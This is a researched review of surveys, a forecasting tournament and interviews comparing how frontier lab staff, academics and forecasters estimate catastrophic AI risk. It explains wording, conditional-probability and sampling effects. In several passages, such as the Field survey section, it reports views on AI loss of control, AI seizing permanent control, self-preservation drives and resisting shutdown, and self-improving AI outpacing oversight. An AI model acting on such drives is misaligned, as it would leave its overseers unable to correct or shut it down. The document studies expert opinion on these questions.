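# How frontier lab staff's estimates of catastrophic AI risk compare with those of academics and forecasters

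## The groups compared and the events they estimate

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For years, mainly specialists discussed whether lab staff put the risk of an AI catastrophe higher or lower than university researchers, safety nonprofits and trained forecasters do. The question drew public attention in September 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him.

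Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts saw the incidents already on record as reason for tighter oversight but not for panic. Insiders and outsiders may really disagree, but they could also seem to disagree because they have different events in mind, or because the people who spoke up were not typical of their group.

### Who the groups are

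Lab staff are people employed by a frontier lab when they give their estimate, whether they run the company or write its software. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, is a borderline case. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he opened his thread by announcing that he had resigned that day. He was therefore a former employee when he posted it, though he presumably held the same beliefs before he resigned.

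Industry researchers are a wider group that includes researchers at any company, such as a chip maker or a bank's machine-learning team as well as Anthropic. Most surveyors record employment only at this level. Lab researchers belong to this group, but if nobody reports their share of it, an "industry" average may reveal little about them.

The "AI researchers" in survey headlines usually include both university and industry researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, regardless of employer. This excluded lab engineers who don't publish.

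Safety researchers are people whose main work is reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some work at nonprofits, some at universities, and some, like Hubinger, at labs, so a comparison of "lab staff" with "safety researchers" counts some people in both groups. Comparing safety researchers at labs with those at nonprofits is cleaner because they have the same profession but different employers.

Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, whatever their employer or field. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large tournament on existential risk in 2022, cautions that their record comes mainly from short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar adds that there is limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical fields such as AI or to distant dates. Grace and colleagues say the AI researchers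 they surveyed know AI but have, as far as anyone knows, no special talent for forecasting.

People also move between groups. Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists him at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and in September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. The rule for assigning people like him to a group, called affiliation coding, can by itself shift a group's average estimate.

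### What they estimate

Extinction is the death of all humans, but researchers often define it slightly more broadly to allow for a few survivors. The 2022 tournament, for example, counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000.

Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. People might survive it, and in some versions they might live quite comfortably. Grace and colleagues combined it with extinction, asking for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two respondents who both expect AI systems to run the world while humans live on under them could disagree about whether that is "similarly" severe.

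The joint wording is close to what philosophers call existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, defines this as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or that its prospects will be ruined drastically and for good. This includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers. Grey and Segerie also include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, so a dystopia that humans run with AI's help would count too.

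"Catastrophe" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The same review acknowledges that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition". The main forecasting projects define a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. That is over 800 million people, and the survivors might still rebuild. Grey and Segerie also use a figure of about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected, not people killed, and give mass unemployment as an example. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which researchers consulted 272 experts, sets a far lower threshold. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms would each count as catastrophic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), $100 billion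 in damage is one of the thresholds for a "major harm event", which is much milder than a catastrophe and is covered by a separate question.

P(doom) is a person's informal probability that AI ends in disaster. Grey and Segerie note that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that many people who state a figure give no date for it.

An invented person shows how much this matters. Ines is an engineer at a frontier lab. She has thought about what AI might do between now and 2100, and has divided her belief among six outcomes that cannot occur together:

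- AI kills everyone, or nearly everyone: 3%.
- AI takes permanent control and kills more than a tenth of humanity on the way, but billions survive: 2%.
- AI takes permanent control with little loss of life: 8%.
- People use AI to start a war or a pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the survivors recover and stay in charge: 4%.
- An AI disaster kills more than a million people but less than a tenth of humanity: 13%.
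- None of these happens: 70%.

She then answers several questionnaires in one afternoon.

| What the question covers | Outcomes Ines adds up | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 3% |
| Disempowerment that people survive | 2% + 8% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, as Grace and colleagues asked | 3% + 2% + 8% | 13% |
| Catastrophe, with more than 10% of humanity dead | 3% + 2% + 4% | 9% |
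| More than a million deaths | 3% + 2% + 4% + 13% | 22% |
| p(doom) | Whatever she takes "doom" to include | From 3% to 17% |

Ines's highest answer is more than seven times her lowest, even though she never changes her mind. There is also no fixed ratio for converting an estimate in one row into an estimate in another. Disempowerment and catastrophe can each happen without the other, although catastrophe sounds milder. A bloodless takeover counts only as disempowerment, and a pandemic from which people recover counts only as a catastrophe, so someone who feared pandemics more than takeovers could easily give catastrophe the higher number.

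### What the numbers mean

These figures are all subjective probabilities, which state how confident a person is. An insurer can count past house fires, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. Grey and Segerie point out that estimates therefore rest on theoretical argument and judgement, with no standard method of calculation. Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different numbers. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

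A single subjective probability is very hard to mark right or wrong. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and humanity is thriving then, the estimate has not been refuted. A long run of forecasts can be checked by seeing whether about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occurred. Superforecasters built their reputations on such checks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that might stand in for the long-run outcome.

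An estimate can also be conditional or unconditional, and confusing the two is probably the easiest way to invent a disagreement. An unconditional estimate covers every future a person thinks possible. A conditional one assumes that something has happened and goes on from there. Ines's 9% for catastrophe is unconditional. Suppose that behind it lies a 60% chance that AI able to do all human work arrives by 2070, a 14% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does, and a 1.5% chance if it does not. Then:

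0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 1.5% = 9%

Now take a professor who accepts both of her conditional figures but thinks the arrival of such AI by 2070 only 20% likely:

0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 4%

The lab engineer and the professor agree completely about how dangerous the technology would be, but they differ about when it will arrive. A table of unconditional estimates would still show the engineer's estimate of the risk as more than twice the professor's, and a reader could easily mistake that for a disagreement about safety.

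Researchers have asked for estimates under different assumptions about AI. Grace and colleagues told respondents in one question to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about extinction, telling them to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. In 2026 it asked its expert panel for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress.

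Some conditions are easier to miss. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, reused a question from Grace and colleagues but added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. Respondents may have read that as an instruction to ignore any efforts to prevent the harm. Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's board contains two conditions. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment (methods that make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), and he says most people "could die" if that happens. He gave no probability for either condition, so a reader would have to make up the missing numbers to turn his statement into a p(doom).

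The two usual summaries of a group's answers, the median and the mean, can lead to opposite conclusions. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. If five lab engineers put the risk of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 19.6%. If the most worried engineer lowered their estimate from 80% to 20%, the mean would drop to 7.6% and the median would not change. Where most answers are low, a few people close to certainty can raise the mean a lot, but nobody can lower it as much, because probabilities cannot go below zero.

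If five academics answer 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, their median and mean are both 6%. Their median is slightly higher than the engineers', but the engineers' mean is more than three times theirs. The median describes the typical member of a group, while the mean also reflects a very worried minority, so a comparison that gives only one of them is incomplete.

### What each kind of evidence can show

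Surveys and tournaments put the same question to many people and record every answer, including the unremarkable ones. They are the only kind of evidence that yields a median for a group. But the result represents only the people who replied, and researchers invite only the people on a list called the sampling frame. If those who reply hold different views from those who don't, the result has nonresponse bias. Researchers usually cannot measure this bias because they don't know the views of the people who didn't reply.

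The Harvard survey is an extreme case of self-selection, because its respondents had chosen to attend an event about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives other reasons for caution in comparing its figures with those of Grace and colleagues. The Harvard survey changed the wording, had respondents choose a range instead of typing a number, and took place more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

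Tournaments involve fewer people than surveys but require more work from each. In the 2022 tournament, the 169 participants spent months writing out their reasons, arguing in teams and revising their numbers, with prizes for good explanations. Because nobody could score forecasts for 2050 or 2100 in time, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. The answers are more considered than a survey's, but they are not fully independent because the participants spent a summer debating one another.

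One sincere public statement can show that someone inside a lab fears extinction, but not how common that fear is, since people with moderate views have little reason to post them. Speakers also face pressure both to understate and to overstate the risk. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", which would make public estimates too low. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. If those who suspected marketing were right, public estimates from lab staff would be too high. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and readers cannot measure either distortion from the statements alone.

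Signatures on open letters are easy to count by employer, but they show only that a person was willing to endorse a text publicly. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. A missing signature is even less informative, because the person may disagree with the letter or may never have seen it. The number of signatures from one lab is also weak evidence of opinion there without knowing how many of its employees could have signed.

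## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

In January 2024 many headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her results are the natural baseline for judging whether lab staff are unusually worried.

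The newest available results are from October 2023. Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 defence of the survey's methods. In March 2026, the creator of the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) was still waiting for them and extended the market's deadline.

Opinion has probably moved since 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked that year which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose a rate slower than the current one and 39% chose a faster one. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so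 their results don't show how much opinion changed, but it is still not fair to compare a lab poll from 2026 with an academic baseline from 2023.

### How the survey works

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 emails bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. In total, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

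The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would be less likely to accept or refuse because of their views on risk. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes to complete the survey.

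No respondent saw every question. The team wrote several versions of the same question for many topics, and software randomly chose which version each person received. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

Question wording changed some forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, would be feasible. Some respondents received probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied the number of years, while others received the years and supplied the probabilities. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Pooled, the two versions gave 2047. Other respondents answered an almost identical-sounding question about when machines could do every *occupation*, and their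 combined forecast was 2116. Some rewordings had little effect, such as adding an example about biased AI systems to a question on how much society should prioritise safety research.

The earlier waves asked nearly the same questions of a narrower group, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) describes that year's survey as being as similar to the 2016 one as was practical. It went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences, and 738 people took part, 17% of those contacted. The expansion from two venues to six in 2023 could have changed the results by bringing in a different kind of researcher, but Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very close to those of the whole sample.

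Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question about bad outcomes was conditional on such machines existing, so respondents who came to expect them sooner had no particular reason to change their answer.

### The risk questions and their answers

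Two of the survey's questions mentioned human extinction. Nearly all respondents answered the one that assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist and asked how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. In 2022, the mean was 14% and 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 38% a year later.

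Each respondent then received one of three questions about extinction itself. All three opened with "What probability do you put on" and named the same joint outcome, extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They differed as follows:

- The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" that outcome.
- The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
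- The century version repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years" at the end.

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | Plotted, no figure printed | 51% |
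| Extinction or disempowerment, century version | 655 | 5% | Plotted, no figure printed | 41% |

In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the three extinction shares in the last column as the share of people who answered *more* than 10%, and elsewhere as the share who answered 10% *or more*. Only the second can be right, because the median answer to the control version was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of that group had answered more than 10%.

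Respondents asked the control version gave a median twice as high as those asked the general version. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The same thing happened in 2022, though with only 149 respondents for the general version and 162 for the control version. Presumably the mention of lost control brought to mind a scenario that people with the general version had not thought of or had weighed less heavily. A pollster who asked lab staff the control version and professors the general version could therefore find the lab staff twice as worried even if the two groups held the same opinions.

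The means vary more than the medians. The general version and the long-run question both have a median of 5%, but the mean is 16.2% for the general version and 9% for the long-run question. This may be partly because the long-run question has respondents divide their probability among five outcomes, which makes them less likely to answer with an offhand 50%.

On the long-run question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A lab employee who expects AI to go well and also fears extinction therefore holds a combination of views that is fairly common in the field.

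The median was lower than 5% in a 2019 survey by a different team, which asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues note that its 524 respondents gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2%.

### Industry and academic respondents

The survey contains one comparison by employer. Across the three extinction questions, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for both industry and academic respondents. On the long-run question, both groups also gave a median of 5% for "extremely bad", but industry respondents were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for "extremely good" against 10% among academics.

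The paper doesn't give sample sizes, means or ranges for either group. The anonymised answers are public, so in principle someone could calculate them. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts (2024) published in December 2024, deals with a different problem, how best to combine people's forecasts of dates. The post announcing it, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, came with open-source code that anyone can run on the data.

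Grace and colleagues do not report separate response rates for industry and academia, but they did compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information to identify each person's employer as best they could. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest imbalance the team found. This implies that roughly 10% of industry authors replied, compared with 15% overall. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, at 69% of the base rate, but seniority made little difference to the risk answers.

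The published analysis does not separate frontier lab staff from other industry researchers, and their views could differ greatly from the rest of industry without noticeably changing the industry median. For example, if one industry respondent in ten worked at a frontier lab, all of them might put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50%, while everyone else in industry answered the long-run question as the full sample did. In the full sample, 42% answered below 5% and 62% answered below 10%. Adding the lab staff would lower those shares to about 38% and 56% for industry, so the median would still lie between 5% and 10%, and quite possibly at exactly 5%, since people tend to give round numbers. The equal medians are therefore decent evidence that company researchers in general are about as worried as academics, but very weak evidence about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

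Answers to the extinction questions varied more by region than by employer. Respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for graduates of North American and European universities. A lab and a university department might therefore disagree simply because they recruit from different parts of the world.

### Respondents who had thought more about the subject

Grace and colleagues also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little".

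One table in the paper shows a much wider gap on the long-run question. Of the people who had thought more, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. These percentages can't be correct as printed. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median would be above 10%, but the next table puts that median at 5%. The two groups, of 1,113 and 621 people, would also account for almost everyone in the survey who answered 10% or more, leaving practically nobody among the other 970 or so respondents. The 9% and 5% are the safer figures to use, and on the long-run question the two groups had the same median.

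The gap is modest, but it matters when comparing lab staff with the survey's respondents. Lab staff probably spend more time on the subject than a typical author at a machine-learning conference, whose paper might be about medical images or recommendation systems. If so, they should give somewhat higher estimates than the average respondent even if working at a lab has no effect on anyone's opinion. The 9% estimate from respondents who had thought a lot about the subject would be a fairer baseline for them. A table comparing industry and academic respondents at each level of thought would be better still, but the paper does not contain one.

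It is also unclear why people who think more about the subject worry more. The arguments for concern may persuade those who study them, or people who were already worried may have gone on to read about the subject, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge as a possible selection effect. If the arguments are persuasive, lab staff's higher estimates would partly reflect knowledge that other researchers could acquire. If worried people sought out the subject, those estimates would mostly reflect who chose to take an interest or apply for the job. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

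### Critics and replies

Soon after the preprint appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had refused to take part because he thought the questions promoted the existential-risk view. Another complaint was that respondents had to estimate the chance of extinction without any account of how it would happen. The survey's funding also drew criticism.

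In response to the criticism that its questions were leading, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. The three extinction questions came at the end. Hardly anyone left in protest, since 95% of the people who answered any question reached the final page. Even if those who dropped out were the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

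This deals well with sceptics who might have quit the survey partway through, but Dietterich never started it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

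The survey's wording experiment gives Dietterich some support. The mean was 9% when the question offered good outcomes alongside bad ones and 16.2% when it asked about extinction alone, but the medians were identical. The median is therefore better for comparing lab staff with published researchers, as is the mean of the long-run question if lab staff have answered the same one.

The complaint about the missing mechanism is fair for the general version. The control version gives a vague one, and the people who received it gave higher answers, so it is doubtful that the vagueness inflates the results. But because the wording is vague, nobody knows what respondents had in mind, which AI Impacts lists among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace thinks that everyone dying may account for only a small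 share of the 5%. Headlines about wiping out humanity therefore overstated what respondents had estimated, and a lab employee who gives 5% to literal extinction could well be more pessimistic than the median respondent.

Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and both have a long-standing interest in AI risk. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. A suspicious reader need not accept this argument about motives. The better safeguards are that the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, released the data and went through peer review. These steps would not catch a slanted question, but readers can check for that themselves because the exact questions are public.

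The results could also be skewed if people who already fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about its future. AI Impacts acknowledges that safety researchers are probably overrepresented, and that a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and among people who had discussed it a few times at most, the median risk estimate was still 5%. This is the strongest reply in the *FAQ* because people who have barely thought about AI risk are unlikely to have responded out of alarm, but it supports only the median, not the means.

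People may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In a study connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public gave estimates almost six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the odds of dying by lightning. Nobody has tested the effect of such examples on AI researchers. AI Impacts responds that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or far more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of expressing a tiny number. Grace and colleagues also found that the people who had thought most about the risks gave higher answers than the rest, although practice with small probabilities might have been expected to lower them.

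Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked about worries instead of probabilities, and its result appears to contradict the AI Impacts surveys. It reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The survey was larger than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people invited took part.

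A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 55% attributed other people's fears about future AI almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of the research. If one group, lab staff or academics, ranked its worries while the other estimated probabilities, the group estimating probabilities would look more alarmed.

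## Surveys and interviews that separate company researchers from academics

Grace and colleagues put all company researchers into one group, and its median estimate of the risk was the same as the academics'. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also separated out the safety researchers. Respondents did not have to state a probability. The survey covered the beliefs that lead people to worry or not, so the answers can show what the groups disagree about, but not how many percentage points apart their estimates are.

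### Field's survey of experts by profession

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included around 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. The safety researchers came mainly from ERA:AI, a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study.

Respondents described their work as academic research (66.3%), industry engineering or research (16.3%), AI safety (9.3%) or other work (8.1%). These published percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, so about 25 respondents had probably dropped out before this question. The industry group would then have only 14 people, and the form had no separate option for frontier labs.

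Each respondent rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. These are the average ratings for seven of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
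| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents and academics differed by at most 0.43 points on each of the nine statements. The industry group was slightly more inclined to think people overstate the risks, but also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The group had about 14 people, so either difference could easily be chance.

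The safety researchers differed much more from both groups, averaging 1.7 points below the academics on whether the risks are overstated. But there were only seven or eight of them, and most had joined an AI safety fellowship, so they are a poor sample of safety researchers in general, let alone those at frontier labs.

Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least about one respondent in five must have agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, since someone can think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that people who talk about 50% are exaggerating.

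Field also found that answers tended to fall into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that AI systems won't have goals of their own and that humans can switch them off if they misbehave. They knew less about AI safety research and wanted AGI sooner (defined here as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists). People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control without anyone designing them in. Safety researchers were more likely to hold the "agent" view and engineers less likely. If the same is true inside frontier labs, how worried lab staff appear in a poll could depend on how many people it reached from each kind of team.

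Another question was when people should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals' answers varied more. The paper reports that "36" industry professionals preferred rapid development, but the group had fewer than 36 people, so this is probably a mistake for 36%, or five people.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field suspects much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Respondents rated how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which must be too low, because 37% knew at least a little.

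Respondents who knew the terms were more concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

This is weak support for the explanation. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation probably comes from safety researchers, who learn the vocabulary at work and are also the most worried group.

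An experiment in the survey also counts against this explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, including a passage on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that left out existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Five minutes of reading isn't much, but if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a clear summary from a respected researcher should have had some visible effect.

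### Interviews with lab and university researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines opinions about AI systems that do AI research, with frontier lab staff as a separate group. The study is based on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which this process speeds up until it no longer needs people.

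Seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier lab, and four more used to work at one. Nine were at universities, including five PhD students. The other five were two researchers at big technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand or control it. Six people feared that the first company or country to automate AI research would gain a lasting hold on power.

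The total of 20 could reflect a large gap between labs and universities or almost none. If all five people who did not name this risk were academics, then everyone at the labs named it, compared with only four of the nine academics. If the five came evenly from all the groups, the gap would nearly vanish. Field and colleagues say the people who expressed minimal concern were largely academics, which suggests a real difference. But the question was how this risk compares with other AI risks, so someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could still name automated research as the most likely way for it to happen.

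The two groups disagreed most clearly about how hard it will be to build such systems. Most lab researchers saw a clear path in which AI that already writes code keeps improving until it can also do the research. Academics' views varied more, and several thought major obstacles remained. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. Former lab researchers had mixed views. In a later article on the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 12 people, of the 21 with a clear opinion, who expected current trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers.

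Academics were also more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Nearly everyone accepted that AI can help improve AI, but many doubted that each improvement would make the next one come faster. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed such doubts at some point. Only nine interviewees were academics, so at least seven doubters worked elsewhere.

Some individuals did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one lab researcher expected gradual, visible change and objected to treating self-improvement as something that will start all at once.

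A lab researcher who sees a clear path to automated research isn't necessarily more frightened than an academic who sees obstacles. Field describes the interviewees as disagreeing about whether AI could improve itself beyond human ability and, separately, about whether that would be good or bad. A lab researcher and an academic could differ in their overall estimates solely because they disagree about whether the technology will arrive.

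The groups also differed in how freely they could talk about recursive self-improvement. Every participant from a frontier lab reported regular internal discussions of it, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. A PhD student said an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people assume that anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. If academics hold back in public for these reasons, comparing public statements will make them look less worried than an anonymous survey would.

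Interviewees offered three explanations for the divide, which Field lists as selection, proximity and hype. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies that build it. Staff then see it exceed expectations at first hand. Companies also have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Like Grace and colleagues' survey, one round of interviews can't separate what people have learned from what they already believed. Researchers could find out a lot about this by interviewing the same people before and after they join a lab.

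### What 25 chosen people can show

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to an interview. They found seven of the 25 interviewees through the literature on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. They also asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. This is a sensible way to collect a range of arguments, but it means that a result such as "20 of 25" can't be generalized beyond the people interviewed.

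The selection probably affected the two groups differently. Academics who have published on self-improving AI, or presented at a workshop about it, have thought about it more than typical academics, so the gap between lab researchers and typical academics could be wider than it appears in these interviews. But some of the contacts came through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have brought in unusually worried people from the labs.

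One author identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude then sorted each person's views into categories for the charts. The sample prompt included the interviewee's type of employer along with the transcript. That is a strange choice for a study that compares employers, because if Claude associates academics with scepticism, it may classify their ambiguous answers as sceptical. Some of the totals are also hard to reconcile. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expect companies to keep their best research systems increasingly for internal use, but in the results only half of the 20 people with a clear view do.

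The interviews are much better evidence than the surveys of why people disagree. Unlike a survey median, they can show that an academic worries about ridicule, or that lab researchers have seen their colleagues' sceptical predictions fail. They can also establish, without a random sample, that some frontier lab researchers consider the automation of their own jobs an urgent danger.

### An academic's view a year later

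AI improved a great deal in the year after the interviews, and academics now find the subject harder to dismiss. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives an academic's account of an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where self-improving AI was arguably the main topic.

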